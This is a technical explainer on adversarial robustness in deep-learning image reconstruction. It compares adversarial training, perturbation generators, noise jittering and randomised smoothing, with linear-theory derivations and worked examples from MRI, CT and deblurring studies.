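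The filter performs worse under per-image perturbations, so it is no longer the best choice. Minimising the clean error plus the per-image error gives a gain of 1.44 on the second pixel, a calculation that Raj and colleagues do not make. The new filter loses 86% of the second pixel on clean data instead of 67%, so in this example using the shared perturbation underestimates the loss from adversarial training.

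Zhang and colleagues note that the per-image problem has no closed-form solution in general, even for linear estimators, but Krainovic and colleagues found a case that has one.

### The best robust denoiser

In Krainovic and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 (Theorem 1 in the preprint), the forward operator is the identity, so y = x + z. The images lie in a subspace, so each is a combination of a limited number of patterns. The weights of these patterns are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The average energy of an image is σc², and the random noise has average energy s² inside the subspace. Projecting the measurement onto the subspace removes the noise outside it.

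When the subspace has many dimensions, the linear denoiser with the lowest robust risk first projects the measurement onto the subspace and then multiplies the result by

α = (σc² − εσc s / √(σc² + s² − ε²)) / (σc² + s²)

if ε is less than σc. If ε is σc or more, a perturbation can cancel the entire image, and the best denoiser returns zero for every measurement. Without perturbations, α is σc²/(σc² + s²), so ordinary denoising also shrinks the image. Robustness requires further shrinkage.

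The formula comes from adding two lengths. Shrinking by α leaves an error of (1 − α)x, and the remaining noise adds an error of αz. In many dimensions the two are almost perpendicular, so the error before any perturbation has length close to

√((1 − α)²σc² + α²s²).

The worst perturbation points in the same direction as this error and adds αε to its length. The robust risk is therefore

( αε + √((1 − α)²σc² + α²s²) )²,

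and setting its derivative to zero gives α. The harder part of the proof is to show that no other matrix does better. Krainovic and colleagues rewrite the search for the worst perturbation as a minimisation over a single number. They then use Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a convex function with its value at the average, to show that every matrix has a robust risk at least as large as the minimum of the expression above. Their preprint proved this for symmetric matrices, and the published version removed the restriction.

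With this value of α, the clean error is

σc²s² / (σc² + s² − ε²).

The table gives the results for σc² = 1 and s² = 0.16. The last two columns compare the robust risk of the best robust denoiser with that of the standard one, which keeps α at 0.862.

| ε² | Shrinkage factor α | Clean error | Robust risk, robust denoiser | Robust risk, standard denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.862 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
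| 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.176 | 0.578 | 0.644 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.242 | 0.792 | 0.962 |

At ε² = 0.25, the robust denoiser lowers the robust risk by 10% but raises the clean error by 27%, which reduces PSNR by about 1 dB. At ε² = 0.5, it lowers the robust risk by 18% but raises the clean error by 76%. This is a poor trade-off unless worst-case perturbations are a serious concern. The trade-off was much better in the two-pixel example because the exact inverse there was so fragile.

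The relative increase in clean error depends only on the ratio of ε² to σc² + s², the average energy of the measurement inside the subspace. When ε² is 3% of that energy, the clean error rises by about 3%, and when it is 30%, the error rises by about 43%.

### Why the loss disappears without noise

If s = 0, the clean error is zero for every budget below σc, and α equals 1. The best robust denoiser then returns the measurement unchanged, as the standard one does.

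This happens because shrinking the output reduces one error but adds another. Multiplying the output by α reduces the effect of the perturbation by (1 − α)ε, from ε to αε, but introduces an error of length (1 − α)σc. The worst perturbation points in the same direction as that error, so the two lengths add, and shrinking reduces the total only if ε is greater than σc.

Noise changes this calculation because the denoiser already makes an error due to the noise, and the error from shrinking is nearly perpendicular to it. The total error is therefore approximately the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, so a small error from shrinking hardly increases it. Shrinking also removes some of the noise, so a little shrinkage removes more error than it adds, and the best α is below 1.

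When the perturbation is shared across images, some shrinkage helps even without noise, because the perturbation is not aligned with the errors on individual images. With ε² = 0.25, σc² = 1 and λ = 1, Raj and colleagues' formula shrinks every component by 11%, although the per-image problem requires no shrinkage. The shared version can therefore overstate or understate the loss.

### Shrinking towards zero as averaging

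In both models, the average of all the images is zero. Krainovic and colleagues' denoiser returns α times the projected measurement plus (1 − α) times this average image, so shrinking is the linear form of averaging. If the images had a different mean, the best estimate would move towards that mean instead. For brain scans, that mean would be a blurred average brain.

An unrestricted network can limit its averaging to images whose measurements lie close together. A linear denoiser applies the same matrix to every measurement, so it pulls every output towards the average of the whole collection, including images that no permitted perturbation could confuse. Standard training on noisy data also does this, but less strongly. It would give the robust α if the noise were stronger, so adding random noise during training can produce the same denoiser.

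### Unequal singular values

Krainovic and colleagues conjecture a formula for the best robust filter when the forward operator is not the identity. They support it with simulations but have no proof. The formula assumes many components with equal average energy. Without noise, it reduces to a simple rule that they do not state.

If we add up the energy that each component contributes to the measurements, in order from the most weakly measured to the most strongly measured, the total reaches ε² at some component. We call that component's singular value r*. The filter exactly recovers components with singular values above r*. It returns a weaker component, with singular value r, at (r/r*)² times its true strength.

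Suppose the singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε² is 3% of the average energy of the measurements, the top of the range that Krainovic and colleagues used for MRI. Then r* is 0.31, and the clean error is 17% of the average image energy, whereas the exact inverse would have none. If all the singular values were equal, training against perturbations of the same size would cause no loss.

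This rule also applies to the simple Fourier model of MRI, where the relevant singular values are those of A restricted to the images that occur. A detail made mostly of unmeasured patterns then has a small singular value, such as 0.014 for the tumour in Gottschling and colleagues' example.

### What does not carry over to deep networks

Unlike a deep network, a linear method cannot respond differently to different measurements. The tumour signals show the resulting loss. In one example, a healthy signal and the same signal with the tumour are equally probable, and a linear filter acts on the deviation from their average. The best robust linear filter recovers both signals exactly if ε is less than 0.0028, which is half the distance between their measurements. If ε is greater, it returns their average for both. At ε = 0.004, its clean error is 0.04, whereas an unrestricted network can have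 the same robust risk and no clean error.

The assumptions about the images are also unrealistic, because photographs and medical scans do not follow a normal distribution on a flat subspace, and their components have very different energies. The percentages above therefore do not predict the loss for a U-Net. Raj and colleagues say that their analysis does not extend easily to non-linear networks.

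Training is also easier in the linear case. Zhang and colleagues show that the robust risk is a convex function of the matrix, so every local minimum is a global minimum. They also give an efficient method for finding the exact worst perturbation for each measurement. Gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps then converges to the optimum. For deep networks, the risk is generally not convex and there is generally no efficient way to find the exact worst perturbation, so adversarial training may stop at a network far from the ideal one.

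At least one extreme prediction of the linear theory holds for a deep network. Krainovic and colleagues found that a U-Net denoiser trained with a very large perturbation budget also returned zero.

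## What changes when a second network generates the perturbations?

With ten search steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) per image, one epoch over 160,000 training images requires 1.6 million forward and backward passes through the network for the search alone. Raj and colleagues replace the search with a perturbation generator G, which they train alongside the reconstruction network f. G turns a measurement y into a perturbation G(y) in a single forward pass. It can also apply what it learned from one measurement to similar ones, whereas PGD starts a new search for each measurement.

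### The loss function

Both networks train on the same objective:

min over θ, max over φ: E[ ‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ₁‖f(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖² + λ₂ · max(0, ‖G(Ax)‖² − ε) ].

Here θ stands for the weights of f and φ for the weights of G. The measurements contain no noise, so y = Ax.

The first term is the clean error, which depends only on f. The second is the error under G's perturbation, weighted by λ₁. Training changes f to lower this error and G to raise it.

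The third term limits the size of the perturbation and depends only on G. It is zero while the squared length of G(Ax) is at most ε, and grows with any excess over ε. Its weight λ₂ is negative because G is trained to maximise the objective, so a positive λ₂ would reward long perturbations.

Raj and colleagues use this penalty instead of a strict limit because it makes training easier, but it also makes the perturbation budget hard to interpret. As printed, the penalty applies when the squared length exceeds ε, so it starts at a length of √ε, which is 1.41 for the training value ε = 2 and 1.73 for ε = 3. In their tests, ε limits the length itself.

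G can also exceed the limit if the extra error outweighs the penalty. If f enlarges a perturbation by a factor q, and the perturbation points in the same direction as the existing error, each unit of squared length adds at least λ₁q² to the second term and subtracts |λ₂| from the third. With the weights used for one of the datasets, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −0.1, a longer perturbation raises the objective if q is above 0.32. The growth stops only when the output no longer changes in proportion to the perturbation, for example because the pixel values have reached their limits. Raj and colleagues do not report how long G's perturbations were.

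### One round of training

Training begins with the clean error alone. Once f gives reasonable reconstructions, each round uses a mini-batch of 128 images:

1. Split the mini-batch into K = 4 parts of 32 images each.
2. Update G on one part to raise the second and third terms of the loss, keeping f fixed.
3. Use the updated G to compute perturbations for the same 32 images, and store them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other parts, starting each time from the latest G.
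5. Update f on all 128 images to lower the clean error plus λ₁ times the error under the stored perturbations.

The next mini-batch starts with the latest G. If each update of G takes a single gradient step, the extra computation is roughly that of a one-step PGD search plus the passes through G. Raj and colleagues give no training times, so the actual saving is unclear.

Splitting the mini-batch makes the perturbations stronger because G has just adapted to the 32 images it perturbs. Smaller parts would adapt G more closely to each image but require more updates. With one image per part and many updates for each, the method would again be a separate search for every image.

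### How this differs from a GAN that judges images

Raj and colleagues compare their method to a generative adversarial network (GAN), because in both cases two networks train against each other. But the opponent has a different job. In a GAN for image reconstruction, the reconstruction network is itself the generator, and the second network is a discriminator D, which scores images. deepinv's *Imaging inverse problems with adversarial networks*, a tutorial for an imaging software library, adds the following term to the usual reconstruction loss:

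E[q(D(x))] + E[q(1 − D(x̂))],

where x is a real image, x̂ is a reconstruction and q is a fixed function, such as q(t) = t. Training the discriminator teaches it to tell real images from reconstructions, and training the reconstruction network makes this harder. The tutorial calls this "adversarial training" as well, although nothing in it perturbs the measurements to cause harm.

A discriminator evaluates the output image, so it can penalise a blurred one for not looking real. The perturbation generator only changes the input. The loss still measures the squared distance between the output and the correct image, so nothing rewards a sharp or realistic result.

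If both versions of the tumour signal are equally probable at some measurement, minimising squared error produces half a tumour, with an average error of 0.04. A good discriminator would give this a low score because no real signal looks like it. Returning either real signal would score well but double the average error to 0.08. The output would look more realistic, but the network would be completely wrong about the tumour half the time, because a GAN can't supply the missing information.

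### Experiments on digits and faces

Raj and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For the forward operator, they used either a matrix of random Gaussian numbers or randomly chosen rows and columns of a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a signal as a sum of cosine waves. An operator's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, so a higher number means the operator is more ill-conditioned.

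| | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image | 784 | 12,288 |
| Measurements per image | 100 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Images held out for testing | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Condition number, Gaussian | about 2 | about 2 |
| Condition number, DCT | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| ε in training | 2 | 3 |
| λ₁ and λ₂ | 1 and −0.1 | 3 and −1 |

The reconstruction networks were convolutional, with seven layers for MNIST and ten for CelebA. They first multiplied the measurement by the transpose of A to map it back into image form. The generators had five and six fully connected layers.

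The study compared adversarial training with three alternatives:

- standard training without regularisation;
- standard training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- a Parseval network, which uses a penalty to keep each layer close to a transformation that cannot enlarge differences between inputs.

For the test, Raj and colleagues used projected gradient ascent with momentum instead of G. The computation was manageable because they needed only one search per test image. Their example images show perturbations of length up to 3 for MNIST and up to 10 for CelebA. Pixel values lie between −1 and 1, so an MNIST image has a length of at most 28, and its Gaussian measurements have about the same length on average. A perturbation of length 3 therefore changes the measurements by roughly 11% or more, far more than the nearly invisible perturbations in some MRI studies.

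The adversarially trained networks had the lowest error under perturbation for both datasets and both operators. At larger budgets, the standard and Parseval networks produced strong artefacts, while the adversarially trained networks produced much weaker ones. The paper plots the errors but does not give the numbers in the text.

With DCT measurements, all the methods had nearly the same clean error, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the perturbation budget. With Gaussian measurements, adversarial training had the lowest clean error, and its advantage stayed about the same at every budget.

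The constant advantage in the Gaussian experiments means that perturbations raised every network's error by about the same amount, so adversarial training made the networks more accurate but hardly less sensitive. The DCT experiments are better evidence of robustness, which came with almost no increase in clean error. They are a counterexample to the idea that robustness always visibly reduces accuracy. However, Raj and colleagues chose the training budget by experiment and warn that too large a value affects performance on clean samples.

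### The CT test

The ICML conference version of the paper adds a test on clinical CT images. Raj and colleagues trained FBPConvNet, a published network for low-dose CT. The network's input is a filtered back-projection, the classical CT reconstruction, which sharpens the X-ray measurements and then spreads them back across the image. They used 884 slices of 512 by 512 pixels for training and validation and 221 for testing.

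The simulated scans used measurements from 143 angles, and reconstructions from 1,000 angles served as the correct images. The perturbations changed the X-ray measurements themselves, so the gradient had to pass through the filtered back-projection as well as the network.

Perturbations caused streaks and other artefacts in the standard network's reconstructions, but these were mostly absent after adversarial training. The paper shows this only in example images and gives no error values for clean or perturbed data. The test therefore suggests that the method can improve robustness on realistic images, but it does not measure the loss of accuracy. This is unfortunate because CT is ill-conditioned, and the linear theory predicts a larger loss for such problems.

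### Did the perturbations act as a regulariser?

Raj and colleagues take the lower clean error with Gaussian measurements as a sign that adversarial training is an excellent regulariser. A regulariser is a change to training that improves results on new images, usually by stopping the network from fitting accidental features of the training set.

Adversarial training could in theory lower the clean error, because a network trained on a limited number of images only approximates the conditional mean. The formula of Krainovic and colleagues, in which the clean error always rises with ε, does not rule this out, because it describes the best linear denoiser rather than one trained on limited data. The linear theorem also predicts little loss for an operator with a condition number near 2, so even a modest benefit from regularisation could outweigh that loss.

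The experiments do not settle whether adversarial training helped through regularisation, though. The networks already used dropout and batch normalisation to improve generalisation, and one comparison network also used weight decay, so any regularising benefit from adversarial training went beyond what these methods provided.

The DCT results raise a further difficulty, because the clean error was no lower even though the images, number of measurements and network designs were the same. Regularisation may have helped here too, with averaging cancelling the benefit because the operator is more ill-conditioned, but the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly on both datasets. Another possible explanation is that the standard networks overfitted less with DCT measurements.

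The operators may differ in scale as well as in condition number. In the MNIST experiment, the singular values of the Gaussian operator should lie between about 1.8 and 3.8, according to random matrix theory. If the DCT matrix had its usual scaling, its singular values were at most 1, and the smallest was at most 0.11. An exact inverse on the measured components would then turn a perturbation of length 2 into an image error of at most 1.1 with the Gaussian operator, but the error could reach 18 or more with the DCT operator. Because the same perturbation budget would be a much harsher test in the DCT case, the different results may not be due to the condition number alone.

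Raj and colleagues report only test errors, but comparing errors on the training images would help to test the regularisation explanation. If adversarial training raised the clean error on training images but lowered it on new images, it would have reduced overfitting. If it lowered the clean error on both, the standard network may simply have trained poorly.

Replacing G's perturbations with random ones of the same length would also show whether the harmful direction matters. The settings could favour adversarial training, because λ₁ and λ₂ were chosen for their robustness results and the study does not describe a separate validation set for the digits and faces.

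*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) similarly suggests that adversarial training may help a network generalise to other scanners and protocols. The paper presents this as a reason to use the method, not as a result, and its network classifies and locates features in CT images rather than reconstructing them. Regularisation may plausibly explain the lower clean error, but this remains untested.

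### When the generator misses the worst perturbation

A weak generator can make adversarial training seem less harmful to accuracy than it is. For the tumour signals with a budget of 0.006, the ideal robust network has a clean error of 0.04. If G only finds perturbations of length up to 0.002, the network can recover both signals exactly under every perturbation it encounters in training, so its clean error and training loss can both be zero. But the network keeps this accuracy because it has not been trained against larger permitted perturbations. One of these can still turn one measurement into the other, so the true robust risk is at least 0.16.

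PGD uses the correct image x to calculate the gradient, so it can find a perturbation that adds to the network's actual error on that image. G receives only the measurement y, so even a perfectly trained G has to return the same perturbation for every image that could have produced y.

The denoising model of Krainovic and colleagues gives a precise example, although they do not apply it to a generator. With average image energy 1 and noise energy 0.16, as before, standard training multiplies the projected measurement by α = 0.862, which makes the output the conditional mean. Given y, the average error of a denoiser with another α is therefore (α − 0.862) times the projected measurement, whose length is close to √1.16. A generator that knows only y can add to this average error but not to the random remainder. The highest expected error it can cause is

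0.138 + ( √1.16 · |α − 0.862| + αε )².

For any ε below 1.08, this is smallest at α = 0.862. Training a denoiser of this form against the best possible generator therefore produces the standard denoiser, so accuracy and robustness don't change.

This would not be visible in the training loss. At ε² = 0.25, the error under the generator's perturbations is 0.324, about half the true robust risk of 0.644. Adding the clean error to the loss, as Raj and colleagues do, does not change the result, because the standard denoiser also has the lowest clean error.

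A real generator may do better on its training set, because every training measurement belongs to one known image and a large G could memorise a harmful perturbation for each. Updating G on small parts of the mini-batch encourages this, since each update uses the correct images. The measurements in the original experiments also contained no random noise. But 100 measurements leave 684 of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions in the kernel, so even without noise, y alone may not determine the network's error.

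Raj and colleagues avoid part of the problem by testing with gradient ascent, so their robustness results do not depend on the strength of G. Gradient ascent can still miss the worst perturbation, as *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) points out. Raj and colleagues do not compare their networks with ones trained using PGD, or the errors caused by G with those found by gradient ascent, so it is unclear how much of the worst-case error G captured. Their experiments showed little or no loss of accuracy, but training with a stronger search might cause a larger loss.

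Some indirect evidence suggests that the generator left room for improvement. In the master's thesis *Generative models and robustness in deep learning for inverse problems*, Raj (2020) also tried interval-bound propagation, which calculates a range for the values in each layer, given the permitted perturbations, and uses the ranges to obtain an upper bound on the reconstruction error. Training then minimises this bound. Unlike a generator, a valid upper bound cannot miss the worst perturbation, although it may greatly overestimate the harm. Raj found that interval-bound propagation required less computation than the generator and gave slightly better robustness.

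### Later work

A limited search, which included 2025 and 2026, found no later study that trains a perturbation generator for image reconstruction. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) cites the method. Krainovic and colleagues list it among ways to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but they used PGD in their experiments. They also mention a shortcut for classifiers that starts from a random perturbation and takes a single gradient step. This needs no second network, so a generator would be worth the added complexity only if it produced better perturbations.

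Other studies have changed the training objective or the kind of perturbation. *On the Robustness of deep learning-based MRI Reconstruction to image transformations* (2022) found that min-max training made MRI reconstruction much more robust to small perturbations but did not protect it well against transformations of the input. The study therefore added a standard training term and a penalty on the difference between the normal and perturbed reconstructions. *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (2020) searched for small artificial features that the network failed to reconstruct, then trained it to reproduce them. The network thus learns to preserve a small detail, whereas in training against measurement perturbations it learns to return the same image despite the change.

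## Does adding random noise avoid the loss of accuracy?

Adding random noise is attractive because it doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation. A small amount can make a network more stable with little loss of accuracy. But some perturbations are large enough to turn one image's measurements into another's. Noise protects against these only by making the network average the two images, which reduces accuracy on unperturbed measurements, as adversarial training does.

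Noise can enter in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Jittering adds fresh random noise to the measurements throughout training and keeps the original image as the target.
- Noise at use leaves training alone and adds noise to a measurement just before reconstruction.
- Randomised smoothing also leaves training alone. It runs the network on many noisy copies of one measurement and averages the outputs.

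### Jittering with two images

Take the two-image example again, with equal probabilities, images a distance D apart and noise-free measurements a distance d apart. Jittering adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each measured value. Either image can then produce any measurement u, so the network that minimises the squared error returns a weighted average of the two. By Bayes' rule, the weight of x₂ is

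1 / (1 + exp( (‖u − y₂‖² − ‖u − y₁‖²) / (2σ²) )).

At the clean measurement y₁, the weight of the wrong image is therefore

1 / (1 + exp( d² / (2σ²) )).

As u moves from y₁ to y₂, the output moves from near x₁ to near x₂. It changes fastest halfway, where the ratio of output change to input change is Dd/(4σ²). Doubling σ divides this ratio by four but gives the wrong image more weight at the clean measurements. The table shows both effects and the robust risk when the perturbation budget ε equals d.

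| Noise level σ | Weight of wrong image | Clean error | Steepest response | Robust risk at ε = d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 25 D/d | 1.00 D² |
| d/3 | 0.011 | 0.0001 D² | 2.25 D/d | 0.98 D² |
| d/2 | 0.12 | 0.014 D² | D/d | 0.78 D² |
| d | 0.38 | 0.14 D² | 0.25 D/d | 0.39 D² |
| 2d | 0.47 | 0.22 D² | 0.06 D/d | 0.28 D² |

Ideal adversarial training at this budget has a clean error and a robust risk of 0.25D². Jittering approaches both values as σ grows.

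No other method can improve on this trade-off at ε = d. Suppose a network's output is a distance a from the correct image at both clean measurements. A perturbation of length d can turn y₁ into y₂. The output is then a distance a from x₂, so it is at least D − a from x₁. The robust risk is therefore at least (D − a)², and the jittered network's risk equals this lower bound. A network with no clean error (a = 0) has a robust risk of at least D².

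Jittering weakens rare details more. If 1% of patients have a tumour, jittering with σ = d/3 shows it at 48% of its true strength in patients who have it, and σ = d/2 shows it at 7%. If half of patients had a tumour, these figures would be 99% and 88%. Averaging also increases when there are many similar images. If 100 equally probable images have measurements that are all a distance d apart, σ = d/3 gives the 99 wrong images a combined weight of 0.52 at each clean measurement, whereas a single wrong image would get 0.011.

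### Why noise as long as the perturbation does so little

The perturbation budget ε limits the total length of a perturbation, whereas σ is the noise in each measured value. Over m measurements, the noise has an average squared length of mσ². For a typical length of ε, the noise level must therefore be

σ = ε/√m.

With 100 measurements and ε = d, σ is d/10. The wrong image then gets a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²² at a clean measurement, so there is practically no averaging. There is also practically no protection against the worst perturbation, because a change of length 0.55d towards the other image's measurement gives the wrong image 99% of the weight.

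The worst perturbation points straight from y₁ to y₂. Random noise of the same length, ε, spreads over all m directions, so it moves the measurement only about ε/√m along that line. With 10,000 measurements, the noise would need to be about 100 times as long as d for σ to equal d.

Weak noise is still useful. A network trained on noise-free measurements has no target between y₁ and y₂, so it may return something far from both images there. Jittering provides targets in this region. With σ = d/10, a perturbation of length 0.4d gives the wrong image a weight of only 0.00005, so the network is both accurate and robust to perturbations up to that length.

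Jittering can also reduce accuracy more than necessary. At ε = 0.6d, an ideal robust network can have a robust risk of 0.25D² and no clean error, because it has to output the average of the two images only for inputs between y₁ and y₂. A network trained with jittering changes its output gradually, so it can approach that robust risk only with very strong noise, which also raises its clean error towards 0.25D².

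### Where jittering matches adversarial training

For linear denoising, jittering gives exactly the same result as adversarial training. Krainovic and colleagues proved this as a corollary of their theorem that the best robust denoiser in this setting projects the measurement onto the subspace of images and shrinks the result by a factor α.

With average image energy σc² and ordinary noise energy s² inside the subspace, let j² be the energy that jittering adds there. For a subspace of k dimensions, j² = kσ². Training on squared error then gives the shrinkage factor

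α = σc² / (σc² + s² + j²).

Setting this equal to the α of the best robust denoiser and solving for j² gives

j² = ( ε²s² + εsσc √(σc² + s² − ε²) ) / (σc² − ε²)

for any ε below σc. With this amount of noise, the jittered denoiser also minimises the robust risk. Both methods produce the same matrix, so they have the same clean error. The table gives the values for σc² = 1 and s² = 0.16, as in the earlier denoising example.

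| ε² | Jittering energy j² | Shrinkage factor α | Increase in clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.830 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.681 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.562 | 76% |

The jittering energy inside the subspace is larger than ε² in every row, and is 4.5 times ε² in the first row. Random noise needs more energy to produce the same shrinkage because, unlike the worst perturbation, it does not line up with the denoiser's existing error.

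If the measurements contain no ordinary noise, the formula gives j = 0, because robust denoising then requires no extra shrinkage. As ε approaches σc, j² grows without limit and the denoiser's output approaches zero.

The result means that robust linear denoisers can be trained with less computation, but it does not avoid the loss of accuracy. It also depends on choosing the right noise level, which the formula gives only for this simple model. For deep networks, Krainovic and colleagues chose the level by testing a range of values on validation images.

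### Why the match fails for other forward operators

In subspace denoising, both methods only have to set one number, α. A general forward operator measures some image components more strongly than others. The reconstruction then needs a separate gain for each component, but jittering still has only one adjustable noise level.

For a linear network f(y) = By, averaging over the jittering noise w gives

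E‖B(y + w) − x‖² = ‖By − x‖² + σ² · (sum of the squared entries of B).

The sum of the squared entries of B equals the sum of its squared gains. Jittering therefore penalises sensitivity in every direction, whether or not a worst-case perturbation lies in that direction. The same formula holds approximately for a deep network when the noise is weak, with B replaced by the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the measurements change the output.

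Suppose the components have equal average energy and the measurements contain no ordinary noise. A jittered linear network then returns a component with singular value r at

r² / (r² + t)

times its true strength, where t is proportional to σ². This is Tikhonov regularisation. The best robust filter that Krainovic and colleagues conjecture instead keeps every component above the singular value r* at full strength and shrinks only the weaker ones.

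The table compares the two in the earlier example, where the singular values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ε² is 3% of the average measurement energy. The jittering level minimizes the robust risk under the same conjecture.

| Singular value | Strength after best robust filter | Strength after best jittering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 93% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% |

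Jittering weakens components that the robust filter leaves unchanged, and keeps more of the weakly measured ones that make the reconstruction vulnerable to perturbations. It is slightly less robust here, with a robust risk of about 35% of the average image energy, compared with 31% for the best robust filter. The loss of accuracy is similar, with clean errors of 16% and 17%.

Krainovic and colleagues also found that the gap was small relative to the robust risk of the standard method in simulations with evenly spaced singular values and with singular values that shrink by 30% at each step.

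Unequal noise could close the gap in this noise-free linear model. If the components are scaled to have an average energy of 1, and jittering adds noise of variance r*² − r² to each component whose strength r is below r* and none to the others, standard training returns exactly the best robust filter. Choosing this noise would require knowing the operator's singular value decomposition and r*. The resulting filter would also have the robust filter's 17% clean error, so better-chosen noise would improve robustness without avoiding the loss of accuracy.

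### Adding noise when the network is used

Gottschling and colleagues argue that adding random noise to the measurements will not fix instability. The output of a continuous network changes little over a small enough distance, so every harmful perturbation is surrounded by a ball of others that are also harmful. Noise would work if the harmful perturbations were isolated points, because almost any extra change would then move the measurement away from them.

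An experiment with AUTOMAP, a network that learns to reconstruct images directly from MRI measurements, illustrates this. It started from perturbations already known to cause severe artefacts. Adding random noise with half the magnitude of each perturbation did not remove the artefacts.

The experiment shows that random noise does not always undo an existing harmful perturbation. It does not test jittering, because the network's weights stayed the same. Jittering changes the function the network computes, so it can remove the harmful ball or move it further from the clean measurement.

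The theorem behind the objection also does not rule out robustness through jittering. It assumes that the network reconstructs two different images well from nearly identical measurements, but a network trained with strong jittering returns an average of the two. The theorem does rule out a network that is robust and also reconstructs both images accurately. In its general form, it gives no minimum radius for the harmful region, which could therefore be too small to matter in practice. A corollary gives a minimum radius under stronger assumptions.

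In the two-image example, suppose a network returns x₁ for measurements closer to y₁ and x₂ for the rest, and a perturbation has turned y₁ into y₂. If noise with σ = d/10 is added when the network is used, it moves the measurement back across the midpoint about three times in ten million. Noise with σ = d does so 31% of the time, but it also pushes an undisturbed measurement to the wrong side 31% of the time, which raises the average clean error from zero to 0.31D².

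### Averaging over many noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is best known from classification, where the smoothed classifier returns the class that the original one gives most often on noisy copies of the input. If the copies mostly agree, this provides a guaranteed radius within which no perturbation can change the answer. A reconstruction has no classes to count. Krainovic and colleagues show that replacing the classification error by the squared error turns the vote into an average,

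g(y) = E[ f(y + w) ],

where w is the random noise.

For a linear network, the noise cancels and g(y) = f(y), so smoothing changes neither robustness nor accuracy. A jittered linear network can differ from the standard one, because the noise during training affects which matrix the network learns.

Smoothing does affect a non-linear network. For the network that switches abruptly between x₁ and x₂, smoothing with σ = d makes the transition gradual. At a clean measurement, the output is 69% the correct image and 31% the wrong one, so the clean error is 0.095D². A single noisy copy gives a higher error, 0.31D², because its output is random, and averaging removes that randomness. The robust risk at ε = d falls from D² to 0.48D².

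This is exactly the lowest robust risk possible for that clean error, so smoothing follows the same trade-off as jittering. Smoothing works with an existing network without retraining, but each reconstruction requires many passes through the network instead of one. The result is a blend of images, which matters if the user needs to know whether a detail is present.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

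*Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel, Macdonald and März, 2020) found that networks trained with random noise can be about as robust as a classical method. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, 2022) found that one network trained this way was fragile. These results are compatible because the studies used different tasks, networks and comparisons.

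Genzel and colleagues tested more than 25 networks on tasks that included recovering simple signals and handwritten digits from random Gaussian measurements, pictures of ellipses from Fourier or CT measurements, and knee images from simulated single-coil MRI measurements. They drew new noise for every pass through the training data and varied its strength so the networks did not adapt to a single noise level.

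They compared the networks with total-variation minimisation, which looks for an image that fits the data and has few changes in brightness. This method has been proven robust under suitable conditions. For both the networks and total-variation minimisation, they searched for worst-case perturbations of limited Euclidean length and kept the worst result from several random starting points. In every task, at least one network was as robust as total-variation minimisation.

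With Fourier measurements of ellipses, perturbations of up to 3% of the measurement's length caused almost no visible errors in the network reconstructions. With CT measurements, the limit was about 1%. Larger perturbations made false ellipses appear. When an 8% perturbation of the Fourier measurements produced false ellipses in a network's reconstruction, total-variation minimisation produced the same ellipses from the same data. The perturbation had made the data resemble the measurements of a different image, as in the two-image example, so the network was not the only cause of the false ellipses.

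Their most direct evidence for jittering comes from training the same iterative network on handwritten digits with and without noise. At perturbations of about 15%, the error rose sharply only in the version trained without noise. Jittering also made a U-Net for CT clearly more robust.

Genzel and colleagues compare training without noise to an "inverse crime", testing a method on simulated data that fit its mathematical model too perfectly. This can also happen with real scans, because researchers often compute the target image from a full scan and then delete part of that scan to create the training measurements. The noise in the remaining measurements is also in the target, so the network never learns to treat it as noise.

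Gandikota and colleagues tested four published deblurring networks on ten photographs with eight different blurs. They limited the change to each pixel rather than the total length of the change. Two of the networks receive the blur as an input and were trained with noise. The other two don't receive the blur and were trained only on clean data. The table gives the average PSNR in dB for the face photographs.

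| Network | Trained with noise | No perturbation | Limit 4/255 | Limit 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPRNet | No | 26.81 | 11.29 | 8.58 |
| DeblurGANv2 | No | 27.13 | 5.65 | 5.23 |
| Deep Wiener network | Yes | 22.91 | 11.65 | 9.10 |
| Recurrent gradient descent network | Yes | 26.98 | 24.13 | 21.43 |

The deep Wiener network lost 11 dB at the smallest limit, while the recurrent network lost less than 3 dB. Training with noise therefore does not guarantee robustness. But the study used existing networks and did not train any of them both with and without noise, so it cannot show how much the noise helped. The deep Wiener network might have been even more fragile without it.

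The recurrent network's advantage may also be overstated. Attacking all fifty of its steps would have taken too much computation, so Gandikota and colleagues designed the perturbations using a ten-step version and tested them on the full network. A search on the full network might have found more harmful perturbations.

The different limits on the perturbations do not explain the disagreement. If a typical pixel has half the maximum brightness, changing every pixel by 4/255 produces a perturbation whose Euclidean length is about 3% of the image's, and changing every pixel by 12/255 produces one of about 9%. Genzel and colleagues tested similar lengths. Every perturbation within the pixel limit also lies within the corresponding Euclidean limit, so a network that withstood all perturbations up to that length would also withstand all those within the pixel limit.

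The forward operator probably matters more, because deblurring is ill-conditioned and the simple Fourier model is not. Gandikota and colleagues found that both networks that are given the blur became more robust to attack as the blur got smaller. The CT network's lower tolerance in the other study fits this explanation, because CT is also ill-conditioned. But the architecture matters too, since the two deblurring networks trained with noise gave very different results on the same photographs.

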